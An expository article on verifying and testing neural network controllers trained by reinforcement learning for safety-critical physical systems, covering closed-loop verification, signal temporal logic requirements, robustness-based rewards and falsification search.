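# Neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning in safety-relevant physical systems

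## The control loop and the learned controller

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that sense and steer it. Examples include cars with cruise control, aircraft on autopilot, power stations and drug pumps. Engineers call the physical process, or its mathematical model, the plant, and they call the component that turns measurements of the plant into commands the controller. Traditionally, an engineer designs the controller by hand, as a formula or an optimisation problem. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks as controllers, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, a computer tries out commands, usually on a simulated plant, and adjusts the network to make commands that scored well more likely. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among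 the safety-critical fields that use neural network controllers. The hard part is showing that a plant steered by such a network will stay within its safety limits.

### Once round the loop

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched into orbit in January 2025, is a convenient example because its control loop is small. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn the satellite to a chosen orientation. Once a second, gyroscopes measure how fast the satellite is rotating, and software adds up those rates to estimate which way it points. The network takes these values, together with wheel speeds, magnetic field readings and the previous command, as a list of 39 numbers. It has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and outputs three torque commands, one for each reaction wheel. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel; when the motor spins it one way, the satellite's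 body turns the other way. The gyroscopes then measure the new rates, and the loop repeats.

The state x is the set of numbers that describe the plant at one instant, and u is the command. The state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, u), where f contains the physics. The controller is a function π that computes the command from the state, u = π(x). Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), in which the plant and controller each affect the other's next input.

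*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a yearly comparison of verification tools. In one of its plants, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car. The state holds the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command u. The car's acceleration a lags behind this command, following ȧ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v², where v is the car's speed and the last term is air drag. The car takes about half a second to make most of the change.

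A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold. If δ is the interval, or control period, then u(t) = π(x(kδ)) from time kδ until time (k+1)δ. The cruise controller has a period of 0.1 seconds, so a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres before the controller reads the state again and updates its command.

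The plant also responds to things nobody commanded, such as wind or friction, and engineers lump these together as disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop as

x_next = x + (F(x) + B·π(x) + ε)·δ

where F is the plant's own motion, the matrix B describes how commands enter it, and the disturbance ε may take any value in a given set. That last clause matters for safety claims. The model attaches no probabilities to ε, so a claim that the loop is safe has to hold for every disturbance in the set, including the most awkward sequence of them.

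### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the policy. After each command, a reward function returns a number rating what just happened. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count less. Djebko and colleagues set it to 0.95 for the reaction wheels. At one command a second, a reward 14 seconds away then counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts less than a twentieth as much.

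Designers specify the behavior they want through the reward function. On InnoCube, the network received the largest reward when the satellite pointed within about one degree of its target and had nearly stopped rotating. It received a moderate reward when the pointing error shrank and a penalty when the error grew. Every step also included a deduction for rotation.

Djebko and colleagues trained with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how PPO works. The current policy controls the plant for a number of runs, with some randomness added so that it tries different commands. The algorithm then estimates how much better or worse each command turned out than the policy's average from that state, typically using a second network that predicts future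 reward. It raises the probability of the commands that did better and lowers that of the others, but limits how far any probability can usefully move in one update, because large jumps can destabilise training. It then discards the data and collects new runs.

Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of experience. The InnoCube wheel network trained for 500 million steps, which at one step a second would be nearly 16 years of flight, so the training had to happen in a simulator. The team then uploaded the finished network to the satellite without the simulator or the reward function, and its weights no longer changed. After such training, the controller running on a plant is a fixed function from measurements to commands. It was trained to score well on average over simulated runs, which doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on every run.

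### Learned by imitation instead

Many of the networks in the verification literature were trained without a reward function. Their developers recorded what an existing controller does in many states and trained the network to reproduce it. This is supervised learning, known in robotics as behaviour cloning. Two cases outside the yearly comparison are similar. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied networks that compress a large table of collision avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, using synthetic data in the style of a clinician's decisions.

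| Plant | Control period | Where the network came from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 0.05 s | Behaviour cloning | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Airplane | 0.1 s | Behaviour cloning | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Rotating rigid body | 0.1 s | Imitates a known nonlinear controller | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Simple car model | 0.2 s | Imitates a model predictive controller | Sasaki and colleagues |
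| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 0.2 s | Reinforcement learning | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | Reinforcement learning | Sasaki and colleagues |
| InnoCube satellite | 1 s | Reinforcement learning | Djebko and colleagues |
| Unmanned aircraft | 1 s | Compresses a lookup table | Bak and Tran |
| Patient on vancomycin | 12 h | Imitates clinician-style dosing | Sirman and colleagues |

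A tool that analyses a trained network uses its weights and the plant model, regardless of how the network was trained. Results on networks trained by imitation are therefore good evidence about the tools but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because a network that copies a well-behaved controller may behave less erratically than one trained to maximise reward.

### What engineers gain and what they give up

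Learned controllers are measured against two older kinds of controller. One is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes its command as a weighted sum of the current error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three weights, called gains, until the plant responds well.

At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of commands that minimizes the predicted value of an objective function within stated limits. It applies only the first command, then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

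A learned controller usually has to replace a PID controller or model predictive control (MPC). *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) collected nine openly available industrial models, from lane keeping to a steam condenser. Five used MPC, and the other four used PID or a close variant.

Networks are attractive partly because they are fast. MPC has to solve an optimisation problem while the plant is moving. Reiter and colleagues point out that for nonlinear plants the solver often has no guaranteed finishing time and may return nothing usable. A network needs only a fixed amount of arithmetic. One of InnoCube's shape has about 11,000 weights, which fit in the 256 kilobytes of memory on the satellite's 40-megahertz control computer. Training a network also places fewer restrictions on the plant model. The usual MPC solvers need smooth equations that they can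 differentiate, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that runs, and the simulator can include collisions, switches and other details that are hard to describe with smooth equations.

The main drawback of a learned controller is that engineers can know less about how it will behave. InnoCube's default controller is a PID controller without the integral term, and its behaviour depends on two hand-tuned gains and a scale factor for one axis. An engineer can reason about those three numbers, but nobody can reason that way about the learned controller's 11,000. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, count this lack of interpretability among the main obstacles to trusting learned robot controllers. MPC also has more specific advantages over a learned controller, because engineers can write a speed limit directly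 into the problem as a constraint and use a mature theory of when the loop settles. According to Reiter and colleagues, reinforcement learning has little stability theory and difficulty enforcing constraints, and a change in the plant or the objective may require retraining on new data.

Song and colleagues trained controllers for all nine of their systems and found that these did not always outperform the originals, especially when a controller had several outputs or had to balance several requirements. In the comparisons that Reiter and colleagues reviewed, MPC mostly performed better when a good model was available, by under 4 percent of cost in two studies and 16 percent in another. Reinforcement learning performed better where models were poor, and also in experiments with real racing drones. The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of approach. In *Augmenting PID Control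 with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of three learning algorithms produced a controller that swung between extreme commands on a simulated industrial plant and never settled, while a hybrid of PID and reinforcement learning came close to the optimum.

### Why a wrong command matters

Control errors can hurt people in some of these plants and wreck the equipment in others. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, too little leaves a severe infection untreated, and the safe range between the two is narrow. On InnoCube, wrong commands to the reaction wheels can quickly set the whole satellite spinning.

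In a control loop, each of the network's outputs affects its later inputs, which does not happen when a network sorts photographs. A poor steering command, for example, moves the car and so changes the next input. Feedback often lets later commands correct earlier ones, but it can also carry the plant step by step into states that were rare or absent in training, where the network's output is hard to predict. Designers can try to prevent this by penalising unstable behaviour during training, but Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that such penalties apply at sampled states and typically guarantee nothing about the states in between.

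### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Researchers have good tools for network-only, or open-loop, verification, which proves that a neural network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a given range. Such a proof covers only a single pass through the network. Closed-loop verification concerns where the plant goes when the network controls it over many steps. The research community runs separate competitions for the two problems.

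Suppose, for example, someone proves that a cruise controller always brakes at 2 metres per second squared when the car ahead is less than 30 metres away. If the car ahead holds its speed and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, braking from that distance uses up 25 metres and the cars do not touch. At 12 metres per second it would take 36 metres, so they collide. The network has the proven property in both cases, but the proof does not cover speed, the delay before the brakes act or what the network does a second later.

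The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype stored its advice in 45 small networks, which became a common test for tools that analyse a network on its own. These tools check properties such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead asked whether aircraft using these networks would collide. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an aircraft that follows each instruction immediately, all of which make the system's task easier. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

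Their search usually found such collisions in less than a minute. In one, the networks sensibly command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid a collision. In a worse case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In that range they could prove the system safe, at least in a version that rounds the measured state before passing it to the networks. Only the flying conditions had changed, not the networks, so no study of the networks alone could have distinguished the two situations.

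Closed-loop verification is more informative than verifying the network alone, but also harder, because it covers the network and the physical system interacting over time. A cruise controller that runs every 0.1 seconds makes 50 passes through the network in five seconds, and the car's state changes between passes. A proof has to account for all the possible states at every step. Akinwande and colleagues report that network-only tools scale to large networks, but that the best closed-loop tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear plants of real autonomous systems.

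It is sometimes possible to get by with a network-only check, if someone first does the work on the plant by hand. Sirman and colleagues did this for vancomycin. In their model a dose D raises the concentration in the blood by at most m·D, where m depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the patient's blood volume. Let c be the concentration when a dose is due, f(c) the dose that the network chooses, and C the highest safe concentration. The condition on the network is then

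c + m·f(c) ≤ C for every c up to C

which involves only one pass through the network, so a standard tool can check it. A separate proof, which a computer also checked, establishes that any network with this property keeps the concentration at or below C for any number of doses, provided each dose has time to peak before the next. The plant has not gone away. It sits inside the constant m, and the guarantee is as good as the model behind that number, which treats the human body as a single well-mixed container.

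## Stating safety requirements over time

The vancomycin limit, that the concentration must never rise above C, is one of the simplest kinds of safety requirement. Many other requirements involve deadlines. For example, an aircraft may be pushed off its assigned altitude by a gust as long as it returns soon enough. Whether a plant meets such a requirement depends on its behavior over a period of time, so nobody can tell from a single state.

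*On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) merges two older lists of such requirements, one from the car industry and one from aerospace, into ten classes and gives an aircraft example for each. The simplest class sets a limit, such as requiring the autopilot's target altitude to always be at least 1,000 metres above the ground. Another class requires a response to an event. For example, when the pilot switches on the autopilot, it must take full control within 10 seconds. Several classes concern what happens after a step, which is a sudden change in the target value. If the pilot changes the target altitude from 8,000 to 10,000 metres, the aircraft might have to climb from 8,200 to 9,800 metres within 180 seconds (rise time) and never go above 10,020 metres (overshoot). It might also have to be within 10 metres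 of the target by a set deadline and stay there (settling time).

Requirements about how a system behaves over time can be ambiguous in ordinary English. For example, "reach 10,000 metres within three minutes" could mean passing through that altitude or remaining at it. Engineers who want to check a requirement by computer therefore write it in a formal language.

### Signal temporal logic

The standard language for requirements on physical signals is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, set out its grammar. The smallest formula has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ turns the state into a number. For a speed limit of 30 metres per second, μ(x) is 30 − v. Larger formulas join smaller ones with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →), or place them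 under a temporal operator. Each temporal operator has a time interval [a,b], counted in seconds from the present moment:

- always[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment in the interval.
- eventually[a,b] φ means that φ holds at one moment in the interval or more.
- φ until[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the interval, and φ holds up to then.

Many papers write G or □ for "always" and F or ◇ for "eventually". An operator without an interval covers the rest of the run.

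The order of nested operators changes what a requirement means. "Eventually always φ" means that φ becomes true at some point and stays true, while "always eventually φ" means that φ may become false but always becomes true again. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) uses the first form for an open-source model of an airliner with a conventional controller. When the autopilot commands a climb at 2.5 metres per second, the climb rate must come within 5 percent of that target in at most 10 seconds and stay there.

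The original wording of that requirement measured the tolerance from the value at which the climb rate settles. Nobody knows that value until the run ends, so Bozzano and colleagues measured from the target instead. The new version is not always stricter, although they describe it that way. If the climb rate settles at 2.4 metres per second, the original band runs from 2.28 to 2.52 and the new one from 2.375 to 2.625, so a climb rate of 2.6 falls outside the original band but inside the new one.

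More examples come from a yearly competition in falsification, the search for a simulation run that violates a requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the competition's formulas, three of which appear below.

| Plant | Requirement | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | Stay above the ground for 15 s | always[0,15] (altitude > 0) | Khandait and colleagues |
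| Steam condenser | Hold the pressure in a narrow band from 30 s to 35 s | always[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure ≤ 87.5) | Khandait and colleagues |
| Car with automatic transmission | If engine speed ω stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, car speed v stays below 35 for the first 4 s | (always[0,30] ω < 3000) → (always[0,4] v < 35) | Khandait and colleagues |
| Cart on a spring | Reach a target region within 5 s | eventually[0,5] (−0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 and −0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.6) | Sasaki and colleagues |
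| Airliner starting a climb | Settle within 10 s | eventually[0,10] always (error ≤ 0.125 m/s) | Bozzano and colleagues |

The cart meets its requirement even if it leaves the target region a moment after reaching it. The airliner has to stay.

### Robustness: a number for each run

A run either satisfies an STL formula or violates it. STL also assigns each run a number, called robustness and written ρ, for how far the run is from the boundary between the two. The rules follow the grammar:

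- For μ(x) ≥ 0, the robustness at time t is μ(x(t)).
- For "not φ", it is −ρ(φ, t).
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t). For "φ or ψ", it is the larger.
- For always[a,b] φ, it is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b.
- For eventually[a,b] φ, it is the maximum over the same times.
- For φ until[a,b] ψ, take each time t″ from t + a to t + b and find the smaller of ρ(ψ, t″) and the lowest value of ρ(φ, t′) from t to t″. The robustness is the largest of these results.

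"Always" uses the minimum because a single bad moment breaks the requirement, and "eventually" uses the maximum because a single good moment is enough. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that a run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive. Because minimum and maximum never enlarge a change, the verdict stays the same if measurement errors shift every margin by less than the size of the robustness.

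### The cruise-control requirement

In the cruise-control scenario of Sasaki and colleagues, both cars are driving safely when the car ahead suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. For the next 5 seconds, the gap D_rel has to be at least 10 metres plus the distance that the following car covers in 1.4 seconds:

always[0,5] (D_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego)

Here v_ego is the speed of the following car, which the network controls. The margin at any moment, in metres, is D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego, and the robustness of a run is its smallest margin during the 5 seconds.

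The car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road. The following car starts between 10 and 11 metres, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The smallest starting gap is 90 − 11 = 79 metres and the largest required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres, so the starting margin is at least 26.72 metres. It is at most 48 metres. A run's robustness cannot exceed its starting margin, because the interval includes the start.

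The length of the interval matters as much as the distance. If the following car ignored the braking and held 30.2 metres per second, the benchmark's equations imply that the gap would shrink by about 12 metres in 5 seconds, leaving a margin of about 15 metres even from the least favourable start. A car that does nothing therefore meets the requirement. It would violate the formula after about 6.6 seconds, so an interval of 7 seconds would have revealed the violation. However, the formula is much stricter than a ban on collisions, because the cars are still more than 50 metres apart when the margin reaches zero at this speed.

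### Recovering within a deadline

The falsification competition includes a magnet that levitates under the control of a neural network. The network comes from a MathWorks design example in which engineers train it to model the plant, without reinforcement learning. Pos is the magnet's position, and Ref is the reference, meaning the position it should have. The requirement that Khandait and colleagues give is equivalent to:

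always[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref| → eventually[0,2] always[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref| )

This formula requires that, at every moment from second 1 to second 37, if the magnet is further from its reference than the tolerance, it must return to within the tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for a full second. The tolerance grows with the reference, from 0.035 when Ref is 1 to 0.095 when Ref is 3. A check that starts at second 37 may need three more seconds, so the simulation lasts 40 seconds. In one version of the task, the reference may jump, but jumps are at least 3 seconds apart, which leaves just enough time for a two-second recovery and one second within the tolerance.

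The robustness follows from the rules above. Let e(t) be the tolerance minus the error at time t. "If φ then ψ" is the same as "not φ, or ψ", so the robustness is the minimum, over t from 1 to 37, of

max( e(t), max over s in [0,2] of min over r in [0,1] of e(t + s + r) )

This formula does not limit how far the magnet strays before it recovers, and it allows the magnet to leave the tolerance again after one second inside. A magnet that repeatedly spent just under two seconds outside and just over one second inside would satisfy it. An engineer who wants the magnet to settle permanently needs the "eventually always" pattern, applied again after each jump of the reference.

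### Why a high return is not enough

A high return does not show that a controller meets its safety requirement, because the return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and good moments can make up for a bad one. Suppose the reward at each step is the safety margin in metres. A run with margins (20, 20, −1, 20, 20) has a return of 79, but it violates the requirement because its robustness, the smallest margin, is −1. A run with margins (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) has a return of only 25, but it satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 5.

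Designers can add a penalty for violations. In this example, without discounting, any penalty above 54 points reverses the ranking of the two runs. However, training maximises the average over many runs, and rare violations barely affect an average. Suppose a controller keeps a margin of 20 throughout 999 runs out of 1,000 and commits the violation in the remaining run. The penalty would have to exceed about 75,000 points before the cautious controller scored better. Discounting adds to the problem by shrinking the penalty for violations late in a run.

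### Turning a formula into a reward

Designers can also derive the reward from the formula. The most direct way is to use robustness as the reward. However, robustness depends on past states, since the smallest margin so far may have occurred long ago, while standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and command. Manganaris and colleagues describe two early workarounds. Aksaray and colleagues (2016) extended the state with the last n states, and Li and colleagues (2017) scored complete runs. Recording past states quickly becomes impractical when a requirement covers hundreds of steps.

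A reward machine, a small automaton that runs beside the plant, needs less memory. It records which parts of the task are complete and issues the reward. The controller receives the automaton's state as an extra input. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) built one for a cart that balances a pole while it drives to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart reached A, and 10 while the cart was in B.

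Some of the trained controllers stayed near A and collected 2 points a step, about 800 in total, although going on to B would have earned about 3,000. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with the formula eventually[100,200] always[0,300] (x < 0), which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. They then ended any training run in which the formula became true. With this rule, all ten training attempts reached about 3,000.

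Requirements with deadlines need clocks as well. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate an STL formula into an automaton with clocks and then into a reward. In their worked example, the plant must eventually reach the region between 3 and 5 and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each time the plant leaves, the machine adds an entry to a list and starts that entry's clock at zero. The entry is permanently marked as fulfilled if the plant returns in time and as failed if it doesn't. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the share of the total weight that is neither pending nor failed.

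Positions near the boundary count as partly inside and partly outside, to encourage the controller to keep some distance from the edge. In the example, the plant counts as 60 percent inside at x = 3.1. Half of the other 40 percent goes into a new entry, and the reward drops from 0.1 to 0.08. The plant then moves to the opposite edge, at x = 5, and half of the new entry's weight is still pending when its clock passes 1. That weight fails, so the reward can never again exceed 0.09 per step, even though the plant is by then well inside the region.

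With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.1 at every step adds up to a return of 1, the maximum. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The method was tested in simulation on a cart, three robot arms and a robotic hand. The controller had to move a position signal above 3 and later below −3, while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either side. All the controllers were trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds, and each evaluation used 100 runs. The competing controllers used robustness as their reward and stored either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or whatever a recurrent network had learned to retain.

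Without the deadline, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100 percent. They beat the alternatives on every plant except one robot arm, where the alternatives were competitive. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs and generally achieved higher robustness. The best possible robustness was 1.5, because a signal that peaks at 4.5 is 1.5 above the target threshold and 1.5 below the safety limit.

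This is good evidence that the method helps a controller learn deadlines, but the comparison changed both the reward and the memory, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The reported averages also count every negative robustness value as zero, which hides how badly the controller did in failed runs. The list holds only 50 entries, so a formula with many deadlines running at once could overflow it.

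Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid the history problem in another way. They convert the formula into a tube, a region of states that changes over time, and base the reward on the tube's geometry. The controller then needs only the current state and the time.

Davydov's point about penalties also applies to these rewards, because training on the formula proves nothing about states that the training runs never reached. The theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues doesn't supply that proof, since it concerns the exact expected return, which nobody can measure from a finite number of runs. A controller that violates its requirement in 3 percent of runs still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 test runs in a row. Manganaris and colleagues likewise distinguish training with a formula, which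 encourages the required behaviour, from verification, which aims to prove it for every starting state in a given set.

### What a formula can miss

The robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment. Margins of (20, 20, −1, 20, 20) and (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1) both give −1, although the first run is unsafe only briefly and the second is never safe. If a learning algorithm improves any moment except the worst, the robustness does not change. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* proposes a version of robustness based on averages, partly for this reason.

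Robustness also has physical units, which causes problems when a formula combines different signals. Suppose a car has a distance margin of 1 metre and a speed margin of 0.5 metres per second. The robustness of "both limits hold" is the smaller margin, 0.5, which comes from the speed. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 1.8, so the robustness is 1 and comes from the distance. Both limits hold in either unit, but the robustness value has no clear meaning. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends dividing each signal by its known operating range.

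*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) points out a drawback of rescaling: a run that is closer to a violation in proportion to the range may be further away in absolute terms. Whether to rescale therefore affects any search that uses robustness to pick the next simulation. In an extreme example from *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), a signal stays between −3 and 3, so the requirements x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are equally impossible to satisfy, but their robustness differs by a factor of about a million.

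Some requirements apply only under conditions that a test may never create. A formula such as "whenever the target jumps, the output must settle" is true of every run in which the target never jumps. Mandrioli and colleagues generated test inputs for a drone and a light aircraft and counted how many contained a jump. When the target changed along straight lines, a common choice in testing, 1 percent of the drone's inputs and 10 percent of the aircraft's contained one. When straight lines alternated with constant stretches, 0 percent of the drone's inputs and 17 percent of the aircraft's did. They propose an extension of signal temporal logic (STL) that describes signals by their frequencies. At least 99 percent of all these inputs met the conditions of the requirements written in it.

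A formula can also be wrong. Bozzano and colleagues give the overshoot requirement as always (target − output ≤ 10 percent of the commanded change). This works for their climb, where the target is −2.5 because the model counts downward motion as positive. In their other test, the airspeed must rise from 230 to 235 metres per second. The difference starts at 5, ten times the permitted 0.5, so even a perfect run violates the formula immediately. An overshoot to 240 makes the difference negative, which satisfies the inequality.

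People often miss such mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag with STL requirements on the players' movements, and asked them to judge whether every plan that met the requirements would win. They were right 45 percent of the time on average. They did worst when the requirements allowed a loss, because they tended to approve them anyway. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. The study used a game rather than a physical system, but in both, approving a faulty requirement is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one.

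Language models can translate English requirements into STL, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that they make errors and need human supervision. It also describes checking the consistency of a set of STL requirements efficiently as an important open problem. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which uses a related logic without real-valued signals, the user only judges whether example runs are acceptable and answers questions in plain language where possible. The software then eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with the user's responses.

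Even a correct formula covers only the requirements its author thought of. A car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway satisfies the cruise-control requirement with the highest robustness its starting position allows, because the margin only grows as the car slows down. To rule this out, an engineer has to add another requirement, such as keeping the car above a minimum speed while the road ahead is clear.

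## Testing a trained controller in simulation

Once a requirement is written as a formula, an engineer can run the controller in a simulator and check each run against it. Random inputs are the simplest choice, but some violations need an unusual sequence of events that random inputs rarely produce. Falsification searches for such sequences by using the robustness of each run to decide what to simulate next. Robustness is a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.

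### How falsification works

In one version of the levitating magnet task, the reference takes three constant values in turn during a 40-second run. A falsification tool would proceed like this:

1. Describe a run as a list of numbers. Here the list holds the three reference values, each between 1 and 3.
2. Simulate the closed loop with those values.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. Let an optimiser propose the next list, using the results so far and aiming for lower robustness.
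5. Stop when the robustness falls below zero or the simulation budget runs out.

A run with negative robustness is a counterexample, and anyone with the simulator can replay it. For some plants, the list describes the starting state instead. In the F-16 task, it contains only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw.

The description chosen in step 1 limits what a search can find. A search over references with three constant values can never find a violation that needs four jumps of the reference. A finer description covers more behaviour but makes the search harder. The steam condenser task, for example, divides the steam flow into 20 segments, so the optimiser has to search 20 dimensions.

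Several kinds of optimiser can do step 4. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current input and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of robustness and tries inputs where the predicted value is low or very uncertain. All of them treat the simulator as a black box that turns inputs into robustness values.

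A search can do better if it knows how the plant responds to small changes. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, used this information to improve an input signal w(t) directly. After each run, their method finds the moment t* that determines the robustness, and the nearest violating state z*. It then solves

λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*, λ̇ = −A(t)ᵀλ

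backwards in time from t*. The matrices A(t) and B(t) describe how small changes in the state and the input affect the closed loop's rate of change. The vector λ(t) measures how a small change in the state at time t would affect the distance to z* later on. Changing the input by a small step in the direction −B(t)ᵀλ(t) therefore brings the run closer to a violation.

They tested this on the steam condenser, which has to hold its pressure in a narrow band. Random sampling and simulated annealing each made 50 attempts of about 600 simulations and found no violation. With the gradient steps added, both methods found a violation in all 50 attempts, after 87 and 62 simulations on average. Gradient steps alone, started from three constant inputs, found no violation because they reduced the robustness from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero. In the violations that were found, the pressure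 left its band by only about 0.002 on average. The method as published needs networks with smooth activation functions, which rules out the widely used ReLU.

### Searching a cheaper model

Some simulators take hours per run, so a testing tool can search for requirement violations on a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator fitted to recorded runs. The optimiser can try thousands of inputs on the surrogate, and the tool then replays the most promising one on the original simulator. If the violation also occurs there, the search ends. If it occurs only on the surrogate, it is spurious, and most tools add the new run to the data and refit the surrogate.

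Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built two kinds of surrogate. The first is a neural network that predicts the plant's state from the input and the time. It lets them use existing tools for attacking neural networks, but for most plants they trained it on 3.5 to 34 million data points, which took up to 4.3 hours. The second is a decision tree that predicts robustness directly. The tree splits the inputs by yes-or-no conditions, and the tool follows the branch with a negative prediction, or the prediction closest to zero if none is negative. It then simulates random inputs that meet the conditions along that branch. In one example, the conditions reduce to the input phi being at most 4.18. An engineer can learn from such a condition where the controller is weak, which a counterexample alone doesn't reveal.

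Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, learn the closed loop's equations of motion. They train a network to predict the state's rate of change, approximate the network with a short formula, and calculate the input that minimizes robustness under that formula. In one run on the magnet, the predicted robustness was −2.13 and the simulated robustness was −2.014. The method found a violation in all ten trials, using 3.0 simulations on average.

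That count is far better than those of the competition tools, but the task was easier. Kötz and colleagues let the reference change freely within its bounds, without the competition's 3-second gap between jumps, and in their counterexamples it changes so often that the magnet never has time to settle. Many of these counterexamples may therefore use a reference that no controller could follow.

### Searching with reinforcement learning

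The optimisers above usually fix the whole input before a run begins, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can choose it step by step in response to the plant's current state. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version of this approach. The algorithm calculates the agent's reward from the requirement. If the completed run violates the requirement, the algorithm returns the inputs as a counterexample. Otherwise the agent starts another run, using what it has learned. When the controller under test was also trained by reinforcement learning, two trained policies act on the same plant with opposite aims.

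The agent's reward is hard to choose because the robustness of an "always" formula gives the agent little information about any step except the worst. CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 falsification competition, uses a causation monitor instead. According to Khandait and colleagues, the agent's reward at each step is the monitor's estimate of how much the plant's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

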